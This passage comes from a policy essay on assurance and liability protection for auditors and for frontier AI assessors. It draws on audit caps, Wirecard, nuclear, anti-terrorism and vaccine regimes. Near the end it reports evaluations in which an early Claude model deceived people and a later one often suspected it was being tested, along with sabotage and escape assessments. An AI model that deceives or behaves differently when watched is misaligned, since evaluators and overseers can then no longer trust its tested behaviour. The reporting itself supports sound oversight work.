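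Australia is phasing in climate reports and their assurance, starting with its largest companies for financial years that began in 2025. In the first year, a company's auditor gives limited assurance on selected parts of the report, including emissions from the company's own operations and purchased energy. The auditor gives limited assurance on the whole report in the second and third years, and must give reasonable assurance on all of it from the fourth year.

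The Australian parliament added temporary relief from lawsuits. For financial years starting between January 2025 and the end of 2027, private parties cannot sue over statements about a company's transition plans, its analysis of climate scenarios, or emissions by its suppliers and customers. In the first year the relief also covers other forward-looking statements about climate. The auditor's statements on these matters in its report are protected too. The regulator can still take action, and private parties can still sue over other statements, such as those about the company's own emissions.

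The relief therefore covers the statements that are hardest to verify, while auditors give only limited assurance on them. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the relief last applies to the report for 2027, and reasonable assurance begins with the report for 2028. The Australian lawmakers evidently saw the relief as help during a learning period, not as something offered in exchange for a strong opinion.

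The SEC did almost the reverse in its climate disclosure rule of March 2024. The largest listed companies would have needed limited assurance on their emissions from fiscal year 2029 and reasonable assurance from 2033. The rule exempted limited assurance reports from expert liability under Section 11, much as Rule 436(c) exempts reviews of interim accounts, but it did not exempt reasonable assurance reports. A firm that signed for the same company's emissions in 2032 and 2033 would have had no expert liability for the first report but, if sued over the second, would have had to prove its diligence.

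Such a sudden change would have been a good test of whether liability deters strong opinions, especially for the engineering and environmental firms that the rule allowed to compete with accountants, because few of them were used to Section 11 liability. But the rule has never taken effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024, while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025.

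### Why some regimes produced strong opinions

| Regime | Level the law demands | Criteria | Protection from liability | What firms have signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US internal controls | Reasonable, from 2004 | Established framework from 1992 | None | Reasonable assurance, about 16% adverse in the first year |
| EU online platforms | Reasonable, from the first audits | The law's text and the platforms' own benchmarks | None in the law, but caps in contracts | Reasonable assurance, with refusals on duties under investigation |
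| EU sustainability reports | Limited | Detailed EU reporting standards | Depends on national law | Mostly limited assurance |
| California emissions reports | Limited, then reasonable from 2030 | Widely used emissions accounting rules | None for signers | No assurance required in 2026 |
| Australian climate reports | Limited, then reasonable from the fourth year | National reporting standard | Temporary, for some statements | Limited assurance so far |
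| SEC climate rule | Limited, then reasonable from 2033 | Set out in the rule | For limited assurance only | Nothing, as the rule never took effect |

Legal requirements explain most of the variation in the level of assurance that audit firms sign. Firms gave reasonable assurance when the law required it, but few companies had a reason to pay for it when limited assurance was enough. The large number of limited assurance reports on sustainability is therefore poor evidence that audit firms fear liability. Frontier AI developers mostly face no legal requirement for assurance yet, although Illinois will require annual audits of the largest ones from 2028.

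The level of assurance that lawmakers require can itself depend on what firms are willing to sign. Lawmakers may avoid requiring reasonable assurance where they expect firms to refuse it, and firms worried about lawsuits can lobby for the weaker level before a law passes. Liability could therefore reduce the number of strong opinions even if no firm turns down a client.

Under both laws that required reasonable assurance from the start, a company met its legal duty by obtaining an opinion, even an adverse one. The auditor therefore did not have to choose between approving a doubtful client and leaving it without a report. The laws differ in how easily an opinion turns negative. One material weakness makes an American control opinion adverse, but the flaw has to be serious, and most companies passed even in the first year. Under the European rules, failing any one of dozens of duties makes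 the opinion negative. When 19 of 23 platforms get the same negative label, readers learn little from it and companies have less reason to avoid it.

Settled criteria seem to have more effect on an opinion's value than on firms' willingness to sign it. American auditors could compare a company's controls with a framework that the company had not written. European auditors had no such framework and were able to sign only by leaving much of the interpretation to the platforms. If a law demanded reasonable assurance on frontier AI frameworks before anyone had agreed what a good framework contains, firms would probably sign, but leave much of the interpretation to the AI developers.

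A required level of assurance also means little if the fee covers little work. Deloitte planned 127 days for Zalando, or about a day and a third for each of the 94 requirements it considered. That may be enough to check that a contact address works, but it would allow little testing of a frontier model's safeguards. American companies paid for far more testing when the control audits began, and their auditors had already worked with them for years.

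Neither Congress nor the EU limited auditors' liability before demanding strong opinions, and large firms signed in both cases. Anyone who argues that AI needs a liability cap first therefore has to explain why AI is different. The best answer is that an AI system could kill thousands of people if the opinion on it were wrong, and no regime in the table has asked a firm to give reasonable assurance on anything that dangerous. A false opinion on a company's controls costs investors money, and a false one on a platform's complaint system rarely gives anyone a claim worth bringing. Firms have accepted those risks, sometimes with contracts that pass them back to the client.

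## How caps, safe harbors and insurance have worked for auditors and others

EY's contract with Google limits what Google can recover from EY, but only legislation can stop people outside the contract from suing. Some lawmakers have capped the damages auditors owe, and others have given much stronger protection to companies that run nuclear reactors, sell anti-terrorism equipment or make emergency vaccines. Someone else, often the victim, has to bear any losses that a protected firm does not pay.

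### Limits in the auditor's contract

Until 2008, a British company could not agree to limit what its auditor would owe it for a careless audit. The *Auditors' liability* chapter of the Companies Act 2006 still makes most such clauses void, but sections 534 to 538 allow an exception called a liability limitation agreement, which covers only what the auditor owes the company. These sections took effect on 6 April 2008, according to CMS's *Auditors’ liability limitation agreements* (2008).

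Each agreement covers one year's audit and normally needs the shareholders' approval. It can set a maximum sum or limit the auditor's liability to its share of the blame. If the limit is less than is fair and reasonable, a court replaces it with a fair and reasonable amount. Under the second type of limit, an auditor found 10 percent responsible for a £200 million loss would owe £20 million. If dishonest managers were responsible for the rest and had no money, the company would bear the other £180 million.

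The accounting profession had campaigned hard for this change. According to CMS's *The Company Law Reform Bill*, it complained that an auditor who was 1 percent at fault could have to pay all the damages, and argued that limits would help smaller firms compete. The accountants' institute, ICAEW, adds in *Auditor liability limitation agreements* that auditors of the largest companies find it almost impossible to buy enough insurance for the claims they could face.

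Accountancy Age's *Testing the water* (2009) reported that very few companies had agreed to limit their auditor's liability and that the change seemed unlikely to bring more competition. John Griffith-Jones, the head of KPMG, had thought that limits would benefit London as a financial center, but that no single company necessarily gained by granting one (Accountancy Age's *Few likely to step forward in audit liability deals*). A company that signs gives up part of its claim against the auditor, while all companies share the benefit if no large audit firm collapses.

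In a survey by the law firm Beale and Company, no audit firm that had obtained a liability limit said the client had asked for a lower fee in return. Accountancy Age's *Auditors struggle to agree liability limits with clients* also reported that no big company was thought to have signed one. Companies that valued their claims against auditors more highly may have refused a limit, so the lack of fee requests does not show that such claims are worthless to clients.

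British auditors kept signing reasonable assurance opinions without the liability limits they had asked for. Their clients had little reason to agree to limits, because they could get an audit without them. An AI developer would have more reason to agree to a limit if no suitable firm would sign without one.

In the United States, an auditor can be disqualified if its client agrees to cover the auditor's losses from the auditor's own negligence. The SEC has long held that an accountant with such an indemnity is not independent, because the indemnity weakens one of the accountant's main motives for being objective. In December 2004 SEC staff confirmed this view and added that an accountant also loses its independence if the client releases it from liability for managers' lies. The SEC's position made British agreements to limit auditor liability risky for companies also listed in the United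 States, and may be one reason the largest companies did not sign them.

An AI assessor that does not audit accounts is outside these rules, so it could accept an indemnity from the developer. The SEC's concern would still apply, because the developer would be paying for the assessor's mistakes. The indemnity would also be least reliable after a catastrophe. If an AI system caused $20 billion of harm and bankrupted its developer, injured people could still sue the assessor, but the developer could not cover the assessor's losses.

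### Germany's cap and the Wirecard lawsuits

Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code caps what an auditor owes a company for a negligent audit. Parliament raised the caps in 2021 after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. The old amounts in the table come from Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021), and the new ones from the Audit Committee Institute's *Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz* (2021).

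| Audited company | Old cap per audit | New cap, ordinary negligence | New cap, gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* explains that Germany's old liability caps applied even to gross negligence, an especially serious failure to take care, and that auditors lost this protection only if they had acted intentionally. Austria's caps rise with the size of the client, from €2 million to €12 million, according to the text of the law on jusline.at.

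The German government first proposed unlimited liability for gross negligence in every company audit. The auditors' institute, IDW, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität* (2021) that nobody could insure against such liability. It expected courts to treat most mistakes as gross negligence, which would expose even junior staff to ruin, drive small firms out of auditing and perhaps leave companies in financial trouble without an auditor. Lenz, a professor of auditing, supported the government because he thought greater liability would give auditors an effective incentive to be careful. Parliament compromised by keeping a cap on liability for gross negligence in audits of unlisted companies.

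The old €4 million cap gave auditors of listed companies little financial reason to do expensive extra checks. Under that cap, a €500,000 check saved the auditor money only if it lowered the chance of having to pay the full €4 million by more than 12.5 percentage points. With a €16 million cap, the threshold is about three points. EY gave Wirecard clean opinions for five years under the old cap, but other auditors under the same cap did not miss a fraud of that size, so we can't tell from this case whether a higher cap would have made EY more careful.

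Listed companies in Germany have continued to get audits since 2021, even though their auditors now face unlimited liability for gross negligence. This is some evidence that auditors will sign strong opinions without a complete cap, but those audits are compulsory, and the law still protects auditors from most claims by outsiders. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* notes that only the company can claim under the auditor liability rule. Shareholders and lenders have to rely on other grounds, such as the rule against intentionally harming someone in a way that offends good morals, which German courts also apply to some cases of extreme recklessness.

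Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after EY refused to approve its 2019 accounts because about €1.9 billion was missing. In 2023 the company's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion (Reuters' *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion euros in damages* (2023)). The old law governs the audits in dispute, and it caps EY's liability for negligence, even gross negligence, at €4 million per audit, or €20 million for all five years. To recover more than that, Jaffé has to show intent.

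Wirecard's administrator will look for proof of intent in EY's files. In March 2017 EY warned Wirecard twice in writing that it had not adequately proved some of its revenue, and threatened to qualify its opinion, but it gave a clean opinion on 5 April. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, Germany's highest civil court ruled in December 2025 that EY must let the administrator see its files for every year from 2016, including sensitive internal papers. He had asked too late for the 2014 and 2015 files. If a cap doesn't apply when an auditor acted intentionally, claimants have a strong reason to allege intent, which can damage a firm's reputation more than an allegation of carelessness.

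Wirecard's shareholders have little hope of being paid by Wirecard. About 50,000 of them have claimed €8.5 billion, but the insolvent company has only about €650 million for everyone it owes (Fiedler, *BGH*, 2025). In November 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ranked the shareholders' claims behind those of ordinary creditors (Sullivan & Cromwell, *German Federal Court of Justice Decision on Wirecard Insolvency*, 2025). The shareholders are mainly pursuing EY, Wirecard's former auditor, because it still has money.

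Thousands of Wirecard shareholders had hoped to resolve their claims against EY in a single model case. A Bavarian court excluded those claims from the case in February 2025 because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the false accounts along with EY's opinions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld this decision in October 2026, rejecting appeals by the lead claimant and 1,076 others (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Shareholders can still sue EY individually for failing in its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers plan to resume suspended suits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026).

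In February 2026, a bank that had lent Wirecard money won a similar right to continue its own suit. *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026), by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, notes that EY then had to defend itself on two fronts at once. It adds that a newer version of the law on model cases expressly covers audit opinions, so investors in a future scandal may be able to combine their claims.

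More than six years after Wirecard collapsed, EY is still in court. The damages cap has not protected it from legal costs or professional discipline. In 2023 the auditors' regulator fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses. If the courts find negligence but no intent, Wirecard's creditors and shareholders will bear almost all of their losses.

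### Australia's cap on claims by outsiders

Australia caps accountants' liability to outsiders as well as to clients. New South Wales introduced the cap in the Professional Standards Act 1994, the other states passed similar laws, and in 2004 the federal parliament extended it to some claims under national law. To get the cap for its members, a professional association has to apply for a scheme, which lasts up to five years. In return, the members must hold enough insurance or assets to pay claims up to a set level, and the association must supervise their training, risk management and discipline.

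Under the chartered accountants' scheme, the cap rises with the audit fee, up to A$75 million for the largest audits. A lender that lost A$200 million because of a careless audit could collect at most A$75 million from the auditor. The lender would bear the remaining A$125 million unless it could recover the money from the borrower or someone else.

Compulsory insurance helps when a firm has too few assets to pay damages up to its liability cap. A firm with $20 million in assets, for example, still has too little to lose under a $50 million cap. If it had to carry $50 million of insurance before it could use the cap, injured people could collect more, and the insurer would have a reason to check the firm's work and charge it more if it was careless.

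However, the Australian cap does not apply to death, personal injury, fraud or dishonesty. A similar law for AI assurance providers would limit their liability to investors but not to people injured by an AI system. Capping injury claims too would go well beyond the protection Australia has given its accountants.

### Very large claims and the failure to agree on caps

In 2006, London Economics and the economist Ralf Ewert studied auditors' liability for the European Commission. They found that insurance covered only a small part of the largest claims. They also warned that a firm can collapse before its debts exceed its assets, because its partners may leave if a big settlement cuts their income for several years. With only four large networks left, the loss of one would have made it harder for big companies to find an auditor.

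On 5 June 2008 the European Commission recommended that EU countries limit the damages that auditors of listed companies could owe to those companies and to third parties, except where the auditor had intentionally broken its duties. Each country could choose a maximum sum, a rule that auditors pay only for their share of the loss, or a limit agreed by contract. The recommendation was not binding, and Germany later increased auditors' liability.

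IDW correctly cited Ewert's study as proof that greater liability does not necessarily improve audits. But the study doesn't show that greater liability never improves them, and the American studies of state law found that auditors gave more warnings about troubled companies where their liability was higher.

An advisory committee to the US Treasury considered the same problem in 2008. The six largest American audit firms told it that they were defending 27 lawsuits for more than $1 billion each, including seven for more than $10 billion. Any of the largest claims could have bankrupted a firm if a court had awarded it in full. Actual payments were far smaller, and the largest in Honigsberg and colleagues' data was $335 million.

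The committee could not agree on a cap. Some members thought the failure of another large firm would do so much harm that Congress had to act. Others wanted more evidence, and noted that the firms did not publish audited accounts that would let outsiders judge how much the firms could afford to pay. The committee instead recommended that the audit regulator watch for threats to the large firms, and proposed a procedure for rescuing a firm that was about to fail, under a court-appointed trustee if necessary.

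Congress has not capped auditors' damages since then, and the four largest firms have all survived and still audit most large listed companies. The prediction that they needed a cap to stay in business has so far been wrong, although they have benefited from the 1995 Act's proportionate liability.

If only a few firms could assess frontier AI models, a lawsuit against one of them could remove much of the world's capacity for the work. A rescue plan like the committee's would preserve that capacity by keeping the firm's staff together while it paid its debts, and injured people would keep their claims. It would do less to reassure the founders, who could still lose their firm.

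### Insurance and the limits of pooling

Large accounting networks buy some cover from ordinary insurers, but they also own insurance companies, known as captives. Member firms pay premiums into the captive, which pays their claims and buys reinsurance for some of the bigger ones. A captive spreads the cost of a lawsuit over several years and many countries, but the risk stays within the network unless the captive has reinsured it. If a claim uses up the captive's money, the member firms have to put in more or leave the rest of the claim unpaid.

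Insurance works best with many small, independent risks. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $10,000 claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and the total will usually be within a few percent of that. Now suppose it covers four audit firms, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $2 billion claim. It expects to pay an average of $80 million a year. In about 96 years out of 100 there will be no claim, but a single claim will use up 25 years of premiums set at that average.

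Insurers pulled back from the largest audit firms after the scandals of the early 2000s. They had only a few similar customers to spread losses across, and little past experience for estimating the biggest awards. Firms were also reluctant to reveal how much cover they had, because claimants' lawyers might use the policy limit as a settlement target. When Germany lifted its cap for gross negligence, Baker McKenzie expected insurers to raise premiums sharply or hesitate to take the risk.

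The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a different kind of policy after Enron's collapse. Under his plan, a company would insure its own financial statements, and the policy would pay shareholders directly if errors in them caused losses. The process would have several steps:

1. Insurers examine the company and offer it a maximum amount of cover and a premium.
2. The managers recommend a policy, and shareholders vote on it.
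3. The company publishes the cover and the premium, so that investors can see how risky the insurer thinks its accounts are.
4. The insurer chooses and pays the auditor.
5. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the policy takes effect. If it finds problems, the insurer can change the terms.
6. If the accounts later prove false, independent experts assess the loss and the insurer pays up to the limit, without shareholders having to sue the auditor.

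Under the plan, the auditor's fee would no longer come from the company it examines, which would remove its main conflict of interest. The insurer would lose money if the auditor missed a serious error, so it would have a reason to hire a careful auditor. In *Choosing Gatekeepers* (2004), the law professor Lawrence Cunningham argued that companies should be able to choose this arrangement in place of ordinary auditor liability. Shareholders could then compare the two arrangements.

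Ronen's plan remains a proposal. It would require insurers to sell the cover they were already reluctant to give auditors. A limit on each policy would make that easier, but shareholders would bear any losses above it. An insurer might also choose a cheap auditor if the limit was low, or dispute claims after a large loss.

The insurer's role in hiring the assurance provider makes this arrangement attractive for AI. The policy would also need to cover people injured by the system, because one that paid only the developer's shareholders would not help bystanders. Insurers would find those losses hard to price, since the odds are unknown and a single failure could cause many of them.

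### Nuclear power

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Insurers could offer only about $60 million of cover, and companies feared that an accident would ruin them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) that manufacturers had warned Congress they would withdraw without protection. They had an interest in saying so, but several had other profitable business to return to. This is among the best evidence that fear of a catastrophe can keep capable firms out of a market.

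The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so injured people do not have to prove negligence.

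The cover protects anyone who could be liable for the accident, not just the operator. If a company carelessly inspected a reactor part, the same fund would pay the damages it owed. That makes the Act a closer model for AI assurance than a cap written only for auditors. The signer would no longer fear ruin from these claims, and victims would still have a large fund to claim on. But someone other than the victims would have to give the signer a reason to be careful, such as a regulator that could withdraw its license.

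Nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents, so they have some reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, although political pressure also played a large part. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, including the living expenses of people who had left their homes. No American accident has yet drawn on the operators' shared layer of coverage.

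Victims of a nuclear accident would bear losses above about $16 billion unless Congress provided more money. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate them fully, but does not guarantee the funds. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because operators do not pay for losses above it. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and put it at about $2.3 million, which suggests that the price of extreme risks is very uncertain even in an industry with decades of safety analysis.

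Nuclear operators could also spread the cost over many reactors. A fund paid for by a handful of frontier AI developers would need much larger contributions from each. If the developers all used the same faulty safety test, several could suffer disasters at once and be unable to contribute.

### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies feared lawsuits if their security products failed to stop another attack. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage them to sell those products. A company applies for protection to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether its technology works. The Act also covers services, some of which resemble safety assurance, such as threat assessments and studies of a site's vulnerabilities.

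There are two levels of protection. "Designation" limits the company's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. The department cannot demand more insurance than is available on reasonable terms. "Certification", which involves a stricter review, also gives the company a defense that normally defeats the claim. Claimants can overcome that defense by proving the company committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave information to the department.

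Suppose a designated company must carry $50 million of insurance and its product fails in an attack that causes $2 billion of harm. Its insurer pays at most $50 million. Victims must seek the rest from their own insurance, government aid or other defendants, and the Act creates no fund to pay them. It also requires courts to reduce an award by what the victim is due from other sources, such as health insurance.

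Many companies evidently value the protection, since the department has approved hundreds of products and services. But we can't tell from the approvals how many companies would have stayed out of the market without it, because a company already selling a product also has good reason to apply. The Act's protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an event was an act of terrorism, and no court has yet decided how they apply to a major attack.

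The casino company MGM sought such a decision after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. In 2018 it sued more than 1,000 survivors and relatives, asking courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because MGM had hired a certified security firm. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, of which its insurers paid about $751 million. The victims received that money because MGM had extensive insurance and chose to settle. Courts never ruled on its use of the Act.

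An AI law modeled on the SAFETY Act would require a public agency to examine an assurance provider's methods before giving it liability protection, which would help keep careless firms from benefiting. But if the agency approved a test that later proved inadequate, every provider that used the test might be protected, and nobody would have to compensate the people harmed as a result.

### Emergency medicines and vaccines

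The PREP Act of 2005 gives the strongest protection of the three. When the US health secretary issues a declaration about a public health threat, companies that make, test, distribute or administer the medicines and devices it covers are generally immune from lawsuits over harm from their use. The secretary issued one for COVID-19 in 2020.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally acted to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. Congress specified that the test is stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness.

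If AI assurance providers had this immunity, a firm that skipped half of its tests to save money could escape liability unless its conduct counted as willful misconduct. Many more firms might then sign strong opinions, but the threat of a lawsuit would give them almost no reason to do the work needed to support those opinions.

People who suffer serious injuries can ask a government program for compensation instead. It covers medical costs, some lost income and death benefits, but only what other sources do not pay, and it excludes pain and suffering. Applicants usually have to apply within one year and cannot appeal to a court. By mid-2025 people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and the program had paid only a few dozen. Claimants, their families and their health insurers therefore bore most of the losses, although some claimants may not have been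 able to show that a covered product caused their injury.

Lawsuits in the early 1980s drove up the price of childhood vaccines and led manufacturers to leave the market, so in 1986 Congress created a compensation program that people must normally use before they can sue. Awards can include pain and suffering, and applicants can appeal to a court. The program is funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine dose prevents, and it has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. A similar levy on AI developers could compensate victims if the law barred them from suing assurance providers. Its rate would be harder to set, because Congress could estimate vaccine injuries from millions of past doses and nobody has comparable records for AI disasters.

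## What frontier AI assessors sign today, and whether they can be insured

Frontier AI developers are starting to hire outside assessors, but lawmakers have not yet created a comparable fund or cap for those assessors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company runs controls on what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks those controls, an independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

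In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditor to finish. They also gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so a developer could hire an auditor a month before writing the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Without suitable criteria, a careful firm could not yet accept an assurance engagement, so it would start with preparatory work and agree on the opinion later.

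Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same pledge with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favored accredited firms. But she is right about the gap, because a developer could probably keep its pledge by paying for agreed-upon procedures, in which the outside firm gives no conclusion.

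### The first large appointment

Anthropic had already chosen an evaluator eleven days before the accord. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees. They will attack its models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

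Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer the funding to come from a shared pool or the government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

The risk of lawsuits should deter wealthy firms most, and Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its willingness to take the job is therefore some evidence that liability does not keep such firms away from frontier AI. But an evaluator can test models and publish findings without signing an assurance opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

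Anthropic also states that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. If an injured outsider argued under Section 324A of the Restatement that Accenture had taken over Anthropic's duty to the public, Accenture could use this statement to argue that Anthropic had expressly kept that duty. The outsider could still bring a claim on the section's other grounds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that evaluators may publish what they find. The company may remove security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged material, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact at the outset defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions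 to be political and commercial decisions.

Redaction could also increase the legal risk of signing. Suppose an assessor concludes that a safeguard works except against one method of attack, and the developer removes the description of that method for security reasons. Readers might then think the opinion is stronger than it is. A careful assessor would want a contract that lets it remove its name from any version that omits an important qualification.

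### What assessors have concluded so far

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. Based on this and other evidence, it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside human control, or by sabotaging an AI company.

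METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model's development, and could not verify all the answers. An auditor signing a reasonable assurance opinion would normally have to test such answers if the conclusion depended on them. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had put the risk at very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with the judgment but criticized some of the reasoning. It was reviewing a written argument, so its agreement depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had gathered.

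Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people often enough that it advised against using that version even inside Anthropic. Anthropic printed the advice in May 2025 in its system card, the document it publishes with a new model. By then Anthropic had changed the model, and it released a later version.

In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no flagrant misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's real behavior without designing new experiments, which would take too long.

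Certification firms have assessed how developers manage AI, not whether particular models are safe. Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can meet the standard by having suitable policies, assigning responsibilities and reviewing its risks.

| Assessment | Conclusion | Level of assurance stated | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
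| METR on GPT-5 | Catastrophe unlikely in three specified ways | None | Partly relied on OpenAI's answers; OpenAI approved the text |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | None | Reviewed a case that Anthropic had written |
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 | Advised against using that version | None | Did not cover the version Anthropic released |
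| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment | None | Model often suspected a test; too little time for new experiments |
| Schellman on Anthropic's AI management | Meets ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate, not an assurance level | Does not judge the danger of any model |

None of these gives reasonable assurance on the safety of a frontier model or on whether a developer followed its framework. METR states its conclusions in positive form, and they address a more ambitious subject than any that an accounting firm has signed a report on in this field. But METR gave its reasons for readers to judge, and did not measure the developer against agreed criteria or reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a defined level.

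The published caveats from METR and Apollo are about the strength of the evidence. They include no statement like BDO's that it accepted no responsibility to anyone but X. Any limits on what the developer could recover from METR or Apollo would be in private contracts.

METR's two favorable judgments are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the liability argument. The nonprofit twice told the public that a catastrophe was unlikely, without the protection of a statutory cap or safe harbor. The economic models predict this behavior from an organization whose assets are too modest to pay a very large award. METR also doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, so it doesn't weigh a fee against the risk of being sued, as a commercial firm would. Its example shows that someone will give a favorable conclusion under present law, but not that a large accounting firm would.

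### A security opinion paired with tests of AI agents

Accounting firms are entering this market too. In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing to sell assurance on whether clients' AI systems perform as intended, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). PwC UK (2025) launched its service the next month, which includes independent assurance over companies' AI controls. These firms did not wait for new liability protection, but a client's controls over an ordinary business tool are a much less dangerous subject than a frontier model.

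The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, went further in October 2026 and partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). This young company sets a safety standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and arranges insurance for them. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners present the result as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines two documents, each with a different kind of conclusion.

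The first is a SOC 2 report, which American software companies commonly use to reassure their customers. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the client wants, for availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. In the fuller version, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. It then signs a reasonable assurance opinion. Anthropic and OpenAI already have SOC 2 reports, so some firms do sign strong opinions on frontier AI developers. These opinions cover matters such as who can get into the company's computers, and the firms restrict the reports to readers such as business customers.

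The second document is an AIUC-1 certificate for a particular agent. AIUC does the technical testing, and an audit firm examines the customer's policies and procedures. Schellman, one of the audit firms, says the testing uses thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. BSI, a British standards and certification company, offers the same kind of audit.

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that schedules operations. The SOC 2 auditor might conclude that only authorized staff could change the agent's settings between January and December. AIUC's tests might show that the agent refused to reveal patients' records when attackers tried to trick it. The agent could still cancel 200 operations by mistake, even if the auditor's opinion was true and the agent had passed every AIUC test. The auditor has not concluded that the agent is safe, and neither the SOC 2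 opinion nor the AIUC results cover whether the company that trained the underlying model followed its frontier AI framework.

The certificate may provide less assurance than buyers expect. Zeltser, a security specialist, warns that companies can meet some of its requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone. He adds that the certificate is based on the yearly audit, so a buyer should ask to see the latest quarterly tests.

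AIUC's multiple roles also raise a question about its independence. According to Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC's staff identify where a customer falls short and then help it fix the gaps. Desai praises the joint offering but warns in the same article that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. A separate audit firm partly addresses this concern. The insurance business may also help, because an insurer that bears the losses itself, rather than selling policies on behalf of others, loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent.

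The AICPA has also published a draft revision of the criteria for the SOC 2 part. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Auditors can keep using the existing criteria in the meantime.

### Would legal protection be enough?

If liability were the only obstacle, a firm that nobody could sue would be ready to sign. Suppose such a firm received a request from a company that had signed the accord for reasonable assurance on three claims:

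1. Before every release, the company ran the cybersecurity tests listed in its framework.
2. Its monitoring system ran all year, and staff dealt with each alert as its written rules required.
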